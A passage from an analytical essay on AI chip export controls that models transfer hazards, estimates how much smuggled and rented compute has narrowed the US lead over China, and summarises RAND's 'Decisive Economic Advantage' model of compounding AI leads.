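The first step is true of export controls, since BIS needs officers and exporters need compliance staff. The second is weaker, because governments also police things to deter attempts or to satisfy voters and allies. A shop may have no thieves because it has a guard. Policing therefore shows that officials would expect attempts if the policing stopped, but it doesn't show that many people are trying now.

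The third step generalises from experience. It holds well when there are many attempts, but an agency that faces only one or two a year might stop them all for a decade. The conclusion survives these objections because it is so modest. It requires only a chance above zero, which could be one in a million, and it would apply to most valuable things, since most have some protection.

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how policing can be only weak evidence of a fast leak. Suppose an analyst first thinks an advantage is equally likely to leak fast or slowly. Suppose also that governments police 90% of the advantages that leak fast and 70% of those that leak slowly. Learning that a government polices the advantage raises the analyst's estimate of the chance of a fast leak from 50% to only 56% (0.9 ÷ 1.6).

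Proven breaches are stronger evidence. If courts confirm a large breach within a few years for 80% of fast leaks but only 10% of slow ones, one confirmed breach raises the chance of a fast leak from 50% to 89% (0.8 ÷ 0.9). Sun's guilty plea in the Supermicro case and the plea deal over Hao Global's 1,776 H100s are evidence of this kind.

The number of prosecutions is harder to interpret because it depends on how much effort investigators make. If BIS doubled its staff, prosecutions might rise while smuggling fell. Many cases also concern shipments that arrived years earlier. Epoch AI's central detection rate of 25% therefore does not estimate the share of shipments that enforcement stops, and its database cannot provide that share because it leaves out attempts known to have failed.

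An advantage that nobody polices may be less safe than one that a government guards closely. Nvidia could sell the A800 and H800 in China without a licence until October 2023. Epoch AI's sales data put deliveries of these chips at about 155,000 H100e in little more than a year, close to the 159,000 that it estimates smugglers moved in 2024. Deliveries fell from about 66,000 H100e in the third quarter of 2023 to 23,000 in the fourth, when BIS changed the rule. Rental provided even more, about 1 million H100e by the end of 2025, before BIS restricted it.

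A lack of policing can also mean that an advantage is safe because rivals cannot take it or do not want it. Whether a government polices an advantage is therefore weak evidence either way.

### Defining the transfer hazard

To get from "above zero" to a length of time, one needs a rate. For each route by which an advantage could pass to a rival, multiply the number of attempts per year by the share that enforcement fails to stop. The transfer hazard, h, is the sum over all routes:

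h = sum of (attempts per year × share not stopped)

If h stays constant and attempts succeed or fail independently, the chance that no transfer occurs in t years is:

chance of no transfer = e^(−h × t)

where e is about 2.718. In an invented case, a rival makes four attempts a year to steal a secret, and guards stop 95% of them. The hazard is 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 a year. Over five years, h × t = 1, so the chance that no transfer occurs is e^(−1), or 37%. Counting the attempts directly gives almost the same result, since 0.95^20 is 36%.

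The table keeps four attempts a year and varies the share that guards stop.

| Share stopped | Hazard per year | Chance of no transfer in one year | Chance of no transfer in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.8 | 45% | 2% |
| 95% | 0.2 | 82% | 37% |
| 99% | 0.04 | 96% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 0.004 | 99.6% | 98% |

To have a 90% chance of keeping the secret for five years, the guards would have to stop about 99.5% of attempts. So enforcement that looks excellent in any one year can still fail over a period that matters to governments.

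Because hazards add up, a poorly guarded route can matter more than a busy one. Suppose the rival also makes one attempt a year by a second route, where guards stop only 70% of attempts. That adds 0.3 to the hazard, and the five-year chance of no transfer drops from 37% to 8%. Raising the share of attempts stopped on the first route from 95% to 99% would increase that chance to 18%, while raising the share on the second from 70% to 90% would increase it to 22%.

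### Where the formula goes wrong

Real attempts are correlated, because smugglers reuse a method that works and one arrest can close a whole network. Suppose all four attempts in a year rely on the same method, which has a 5% chance of working that year. The five-year chance of no transfer then rises from 37% to 77%, but in a year when the method works, all four attempts succeed.

Closing one route can also increase attempts on another. The H20 restriction of 2025, for example, increased demand for smuggled chips. A sum of hazards measured before the change would not include this increase.

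The rates also change over time, because BIS has revised its rules on chips almost every year since 2022. If we know the hazard for each year, we can add them up. For example, hazards of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3 in successive years total 1, which again gives a 37% chance of no transfer in five years.

Usually nobody knows the rate, and using an average makes a lead look less safe than it is. Suppose h is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.38, which average 0.2. The chance of no transfer in five years is 90% at the lower rate and 15% at the higher one, so the overall chance is 53%. If h were known to be 0.2, it would be 37%. If five years then pass without a transfer, the chance that h is 0.02 rises from 50% to 86%. This reasoning works only if the owner would notice a transfer. If a spy copied a company's model, the company might see no change.

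### Losing the whole or losing a part

The survival formula is useful when a single success can transfer the whole advantage, as with the weights of a closed model. It is almost useless for smuggled chips. The first restricted chips reached China years ago, so the chance of "no transfer" is already zero, yet the lead in compute is still large.

For a continuing leak, the size of each success matters as much as the number:

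compute leaked per year = attempts per year × share not stopped × average size of a shipment

If smugglers attempted four shipments of 10,000 H100e a year and enforcement stopped 95% of them, an average of 2,000 H100e a year would get through. That rate of 0.2 successful attempts a year would hardly affect the compute lead, although the same rate of successful theft would probably lose a secret within five years.

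A hazard rate can still be useful for chips if one states in advance which part of the advantage has to be lost. For instance, one could ask how likely the American lead is to fall below five to one in any given year. The answer would depend on legal sales and Chinese production as well as smuggling.

The parts of the lead also differ in how they can pass and whether suppliers can take them back.

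| Advantage | How it can reach China | How quickly | Can suppliers withdraw it later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Licensed sales or smuggling | One shipment at a time | No, though newer chips soon outclass them |
| Rented computing | A contract with a data centre abroad | As soon as the customer connects | Yes, if they know who the customer is |
| Fabs | Tools, parts and experienced engineers | Over years | Partly, by ending servicing and spare parts |
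| Electricity grids | No transfer; China builds its own | Over decades | There is nothing to withdraw |
| Models | Stolen or published weights, or distillation | At once for weights, gradually for distillation | Not weights, but they can close accounts that distil models |

Cutting off access to rented chips prevents further use, but a company that has already rented 10,000 chips for three months to train a model keeps the model.

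Smuggled chips stay in China, but their share of the world's compute shrinks quickly. The 660,000 H100e that Epoch estimates were smuggled made up about 3% of the total at the end of 2025. If the total grows 2.5-fold a year, they will make up about 1.2% at the end of 2026 and 0.5% a year later.

### What smuggling has cost the lead so far

Epoch's published figures allow a rough calculation of how far smuggling has set the lead back, though Epoch has not made it itself. If 660,000 H100e was about 3% of the world's stock, the stock was about 22 million H100e. Epoch also says that the nearly 300,000 H100e in known allegations would equal about a quarter of what China had bought legally or made at home, which implies that those two sources supplied about 1.2 million H100e.

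Without smuggling, China would have had 1.2 million H100e and the rest of the world 20.8 million, a ratio of 17.3. Smuggled chips count in the world total because Nvidia sold them to someone, but Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* leaves them out of the Chinese share. The calculation therefore moves 660,000 H100e from one side to the other:

(20.8 − 0.66) ÷ (1.2 + 0.66) = 20.1 ÷ 1.86 ≈ 10.8

The smuggled chips reduced the rest of the world's compute by only 3% but increased China's by 55%, so China's gain accounts for nearly all the change in the ratio between them.

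If China then stood still and compute elsewhere grew 2.5-fold a year, the time needed to get back to the old ratio would be:

years = log(17.3 ÷ 10.8) ÷ log(2.5) ≈ 0.51

That is about six months. The table repeats the calculation for the ends of Epoch's 90% range.

| Smuggled by the end of 2025 | China's total | Ratio after smuggling | Time to return to 17 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 290,000 H100e | 1.5 million | 14 | 3 months |
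| 660,000 H100e | 1.9 million | 11 | 6 months |
| 1.6 million H100e | 2.8 million | 7 | 12 months |

These ratios are higher than the American lead given earlier because they compare China with all other countries combined. They also depend on rounded inputs. Epoch AI elsewhere puts total sales at about 20 million H100e, and ChinaTalk puts China's legal and domestically made compute at 1.4 million. With those figures, smuggling cuts the ratio from about 13 to 9, and the recovery still takes between five and six months.

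Epoch AI's 2.5-fold figure is the yearly growth in quarterly chip sales, but the recovery time depends on growth in the total stock. The two rates are currently close. Chip designers sold about 12 million H100e in 2025, so 2.5-fold growth would mean sales of 30 million in 2026. Adding those to a stock of 20 million would make 50 million, which is also a 2.5-fold increase. The stock tripled in 2025, and at that rate recovery would take about five months. If growth slowed to a doubling each year, recovery would take about eight months.

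### If China does not stand still

The assumption that China adds nothing makes the leak look less important than it is. If China's stock also grows, the rest of the world regains its ratio only through the difference between the two growth rates:

years = log(17.3 ÷ 10.8) ÷ log(2.5 ÷ China's yearly growth)

The next table starts from China's 1.86 million H100e and adds one source at a time. It uses Epoch's forecast of about 900,000 H100e from Huawei in 2026 and assumes that smugglers move 480,000, as in 2025. The last source is the H200s that Nvidia made for Chinese customers. IFP estimates that Nvidia had made about 250,000 of them by early March 2026, when it reportedly paused production to wait for import approval from Beijing.

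| Added to China's stock in a year | China's growth | Time to return to 17 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 6 months |
| Huawei's chips | 1.5-fold | 11 months |
| The same, plus smuggling at the 2025 rate | 1.7-fold | 16 months |
| The same, plus 250,000 H200s | 1.9-fold | 20 months |
| Enough to match growth elsewhere | 2.5-fold | Never |

Every row except the first depends on China sustaining the same percentage growth until the ratio recovers. That becomes harder each year because 1.9-fold growth from a larger stock takes many more chips. The table also leaves out smaller Chinese chipmakers, which would lengthen the recovery.

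The H200s show how a lead can shrink even when no one breaks the rules. If all 250,000 had reached China on top of the smuggled chips, the ratio at the end of 2025 would have been between 9 and 10 instead of about 11. IFP reports that Nvidia moved capacity to its Vera Rubin chips for American customers during the pause, and that Huang said in mid-March the company would start making H200s for China again.

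CNAS (2026) finds that chip production now limits how fast the world can add AI compute. When factories are full, each chip that goes to China leaves one fewer for other customers. This affects an American developer waiting for chips more than it affects the ratio of American to Chinese compute, because a few hundred thousand chips are a small part of the stock outside China.

Rental affects the compute each side can use more than smuggling does. Moving another 1 million H100e from the rest of the world to China reduces the ratio from about 11 to under 7.

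### A leak sets a limit

A leak that takes a steady share of new chips does not by itself end a lead. Suppose a share c of all new compute goes to China every year, counting home production, legal purchases and smuggling together. As old chips become a smaller part of the total, the ratio of the rest of the world to China approaches:

long-run ratio = (1 − c) ÷ c

Smugglers moved about 4% of the compute sold in 2025. If China's only new chips were smuggled and that share held, the rest of the world would eventually have 24 times as much compute as China. If China obtained 10% of new compute from all sources, the ratio would approach 9 to 1, and at 25% it would approach 3 to 1. China would eventually match the rest of the world only if it obtained half of all new compute.

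Epoch AI estimates from customs and production data that about 10% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to China, which implies a ratio of about 9 to 1, slightly below the 11 to 1 calculated from ownership and smuggling. The two figures agree fairly well, given that Chinese import records may capture some smuggled servers and Epoch AI's estimate also covers part of 2026.

In April 2026, before it published its smuggling estimate, Epoch AI judged that smuggling was unlikely to bring in the millions of chips China would need to significantly narrow the gap with the largest American cloud companies. The median of its later estimate does not change that judgement. Epoch AI also found that China's share of legally owned compute had been falling. For the lead to keep shrinking, China would have to obtain a larger share of new chips every year, and smuggling would have to grow faster than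 the market to supply it.

### RAND's model of leads that compound

The calculations so far treat each side's growth as given. A lead could also affect growth, for instance if the leader earns more from AI and spends the money on more chips. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, published by RAND in February 2026, the economist Tobias Sytsma models when a temporary lead in artificial general intelligence (AGI) becomes self-reinforcing. He assumes an AI that can replace human workers in any task, so the model describes a possible future economy more than the present one.

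The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks three gaps between them. The technology gap compares how capable their AI systems are, the deployment gap how widely their economies use AI, and the hardware gap how much capacity they have to run it. Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio, so zero means that the blocs are level and 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much. After the initial head start fades, the gaps change each year as follows:

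change in technology gap = a × technology gap + b × usable deployment gap

change in deployment gap = c × technology gap + d × deployment gap − penalty if hardware is scarce

change in hardware gap = m × income gap + g × hardware gap

The coefficients a, d and g describe how each gap changes on its own. A negative value means the gap fades, as it would if the follower copied the leader's methods or built its own data centres. At a = −0.14, half the technology gap disappears in five years. A positive a means better AI speeds up AI research, so the technology gap widens on its own.

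The other three link the gaps. The leader learns from using AI widely (b), better AI leads to wider use (c), and the leader reinvests extra income in hardware (m). The income gap depends on technology, usable deployment and ordinary capital such as machines and buildings.

Whether a lead shrinks or compounds depends on which set of forces is stronger. When a, d and g are negative and hardware is plentiful, the lead compounds if:

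b × c > a × d

When hardware is scarce, the leader cannot use AI more widely than its chips allow. If capital adjusts quickly, the lead then compounds if:

b × m > a × (g + m)

In one example, which Sytsma calls a stable gap, a, d and g are all −0.15, b = 0.2, c = 0.4 and m = 0.05. With plentiful hardware the lead would compound, because 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 is greater than 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225. With scarce hardware it would not, because 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 is less than 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.015. A shortage of chips can therefore keep a lead from compounding. But if m rose to 0.07, the lead would compound even with scarce hardware, because 0.2 × 0.07 = 0.014 is greater than 0.15 × 0.08 = 0.012. The leader's extra income would then buy chips faster than its hardware advantage faded.

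If a is positive, either condition is met automatically across the values that Sytsma tested, however small a is.

### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, drawing most coefficients at random from wide ranges. He varied how long the head start was and how quickly investment responds to profits. The table gives the results after 20 simulated years, and each range in it covers both slow and fast investment.

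| Head start | Lead shrinks | Lead reaches a 100-fold gap in income |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20–24% of runs | 39–46% |
| 6 months | 20–22% | 45–53% |
| 12 months | 20–21% | 46–57% |
| 24 months | 20–22% | 58–62% |

In the remaining runs, the lead was compounding but had not reached 100-fold, and the leader's income after 20 years was on average only about 30% above the follower's.

A longer head start made extreme outcomes more common but hardly changed how often leads shrank. In this model, the feedback between technology, use and investment determines whether a lead lasts, and the head start mainly affects how large the lead becomes.

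The percentages depend heavily on the range for a, which runs from −0.30 to 0.50, and are not probabilities for the real world. If every value in that range is equally likely, a is positive in 62.5% of runs, and a positive a is enough to make the lead compound. Most of the compounding therefore follows from the choice of range.

The results are much less dramatic without this effect. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, a was positive in 1,942. Of the roughly 1,500 runs in which a was negative, only 82, or about 5%, reached that gap. Reinvestment in hardware drove the gap in 80 of these runs, and the loop between learning and wider use drove it in the other two.

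Sytsma based the lower end of the range on how quickly research loses its value and the upper end on estimates of how much automated AI research could speed up software progress. But he had to assume that the follower would fail to copy a quarter of that speed-up. He also drew b and c from the whole range between 0 and 1 because no historical evidence exists for either.

Sytsma's range for a may not include copying as fast as has been seen in AI so far. At the lower end, a = −0.30, a technology gap takes 2.3 years to halve, while the best open-weight models have recently matched American models after four to seven months. The comparison is loose, because matching a model released months ago is different from closing the gap with a leader that keeps improving. But if methods spread faster than Sytsma allowed, more of the leads in his simulations should have shrunk.

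In his summary essay, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma puts the median time to a 100-fold gap at about 10 years when AI speeds up its own development and about 14.5 years when it does not. The fastest runs took about three years.

### Who intervenes in the model

Sytsma also tested policies that the follower could use to prevent a 100-fold gap. One, "full-stack denial", limits the leader's access to advanced chips, its supply chains and its ability to expand. When the follower began the strongest version once the leader's income was five times its own, the policy prevented the gap in 93% of cases without self-improving AI and 12% of cases with it. A second policy, which limited how widely other countries used the leader's AI, prevented the gap in 19% and 1% of cases, respectively.

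These results do not show how well American chip controls work, because the United States leads the compute race. China's restrictions on rare earths are a closer parallel, since they could slow the leader's supply of chips and equipment.

Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. This fits the cases with self-improving AI, where even strong denial became much less effective as the gap widened. Without self-improving AI, strong denial worked almost equally well at several early starting points, so acting early helped less.

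### Technology transfer in the model

*Decisive Economic Advantage* represents copying only through the rates at which the gaps fade. Sytsma does not model how technology moves, whether through trade, foreign investment or people who change jobs. The model has no separate term for smuggling or theft, and its coefficient a combines deliberate copying with the follower's own research. A policy that stopped half of all distillation would change a, but the model does not show by how much.

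The model's equations also allow only gradual change, so they leave out sudden events such as the theft of the leader's best AI model, which would nearly close the technology gap in a day. One can still use them to work out what might follow. If the conditions for compounding hold, the leader would keep its advantages in deployment and hardware, and these would start to rebuild the gap. Otherwise, the theft would speed up a decline that had already begun.

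The essay also argues, in discussing DeepSeek, that a more efficient model can close a gap in capability without closing the gaps in use and infrastructure. Sytsma therefore thinks that controls meant to keep the best models from China may be necessary but not sufficient, since China could also gain an advantage by deploying AI more widely.

### Growing with a leak, ending without one

A lead grows despite leakage when the leader gains more than it loses. In Sytsma's "development flywheel" illustration, a, the yearly effect of copying and other catch-up on the technology gap, is −0.2, and b, the yearly effect of learning from wider use, is 0.9. If the technology and deployment gaps both start at 1 and hardware is plentiful, the technology gap initially grows by 0.7 a year, even though the follower is steadily acquiring the leader's technology.

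The same can happen with chips alone. Suppose the leader has 20 million H100e and its rival has 2 million. In one year, the leader's suppliers make another 30 million, but smugglers divert 4% of these, or 1.2 million, to the rival. The rival also makes 1 million of its own. The leader ends the year with 48.8 million and the rival with 4.2 million. The ratio has risen from 10 to 11.6, even though smuggling supplied more than half of the rival's new compute.

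A lead can also end without any leakage. Suppose an electricity shortage limits the growth of the same leader's usable compute to 20% a year, while the rival doubles its compute every year using chips from its own factories. The ratio of the leader's compute to the rival's would fall by 40% a year, and the rival would catch up in about four and a half years even if enforcement against smuggling improved.
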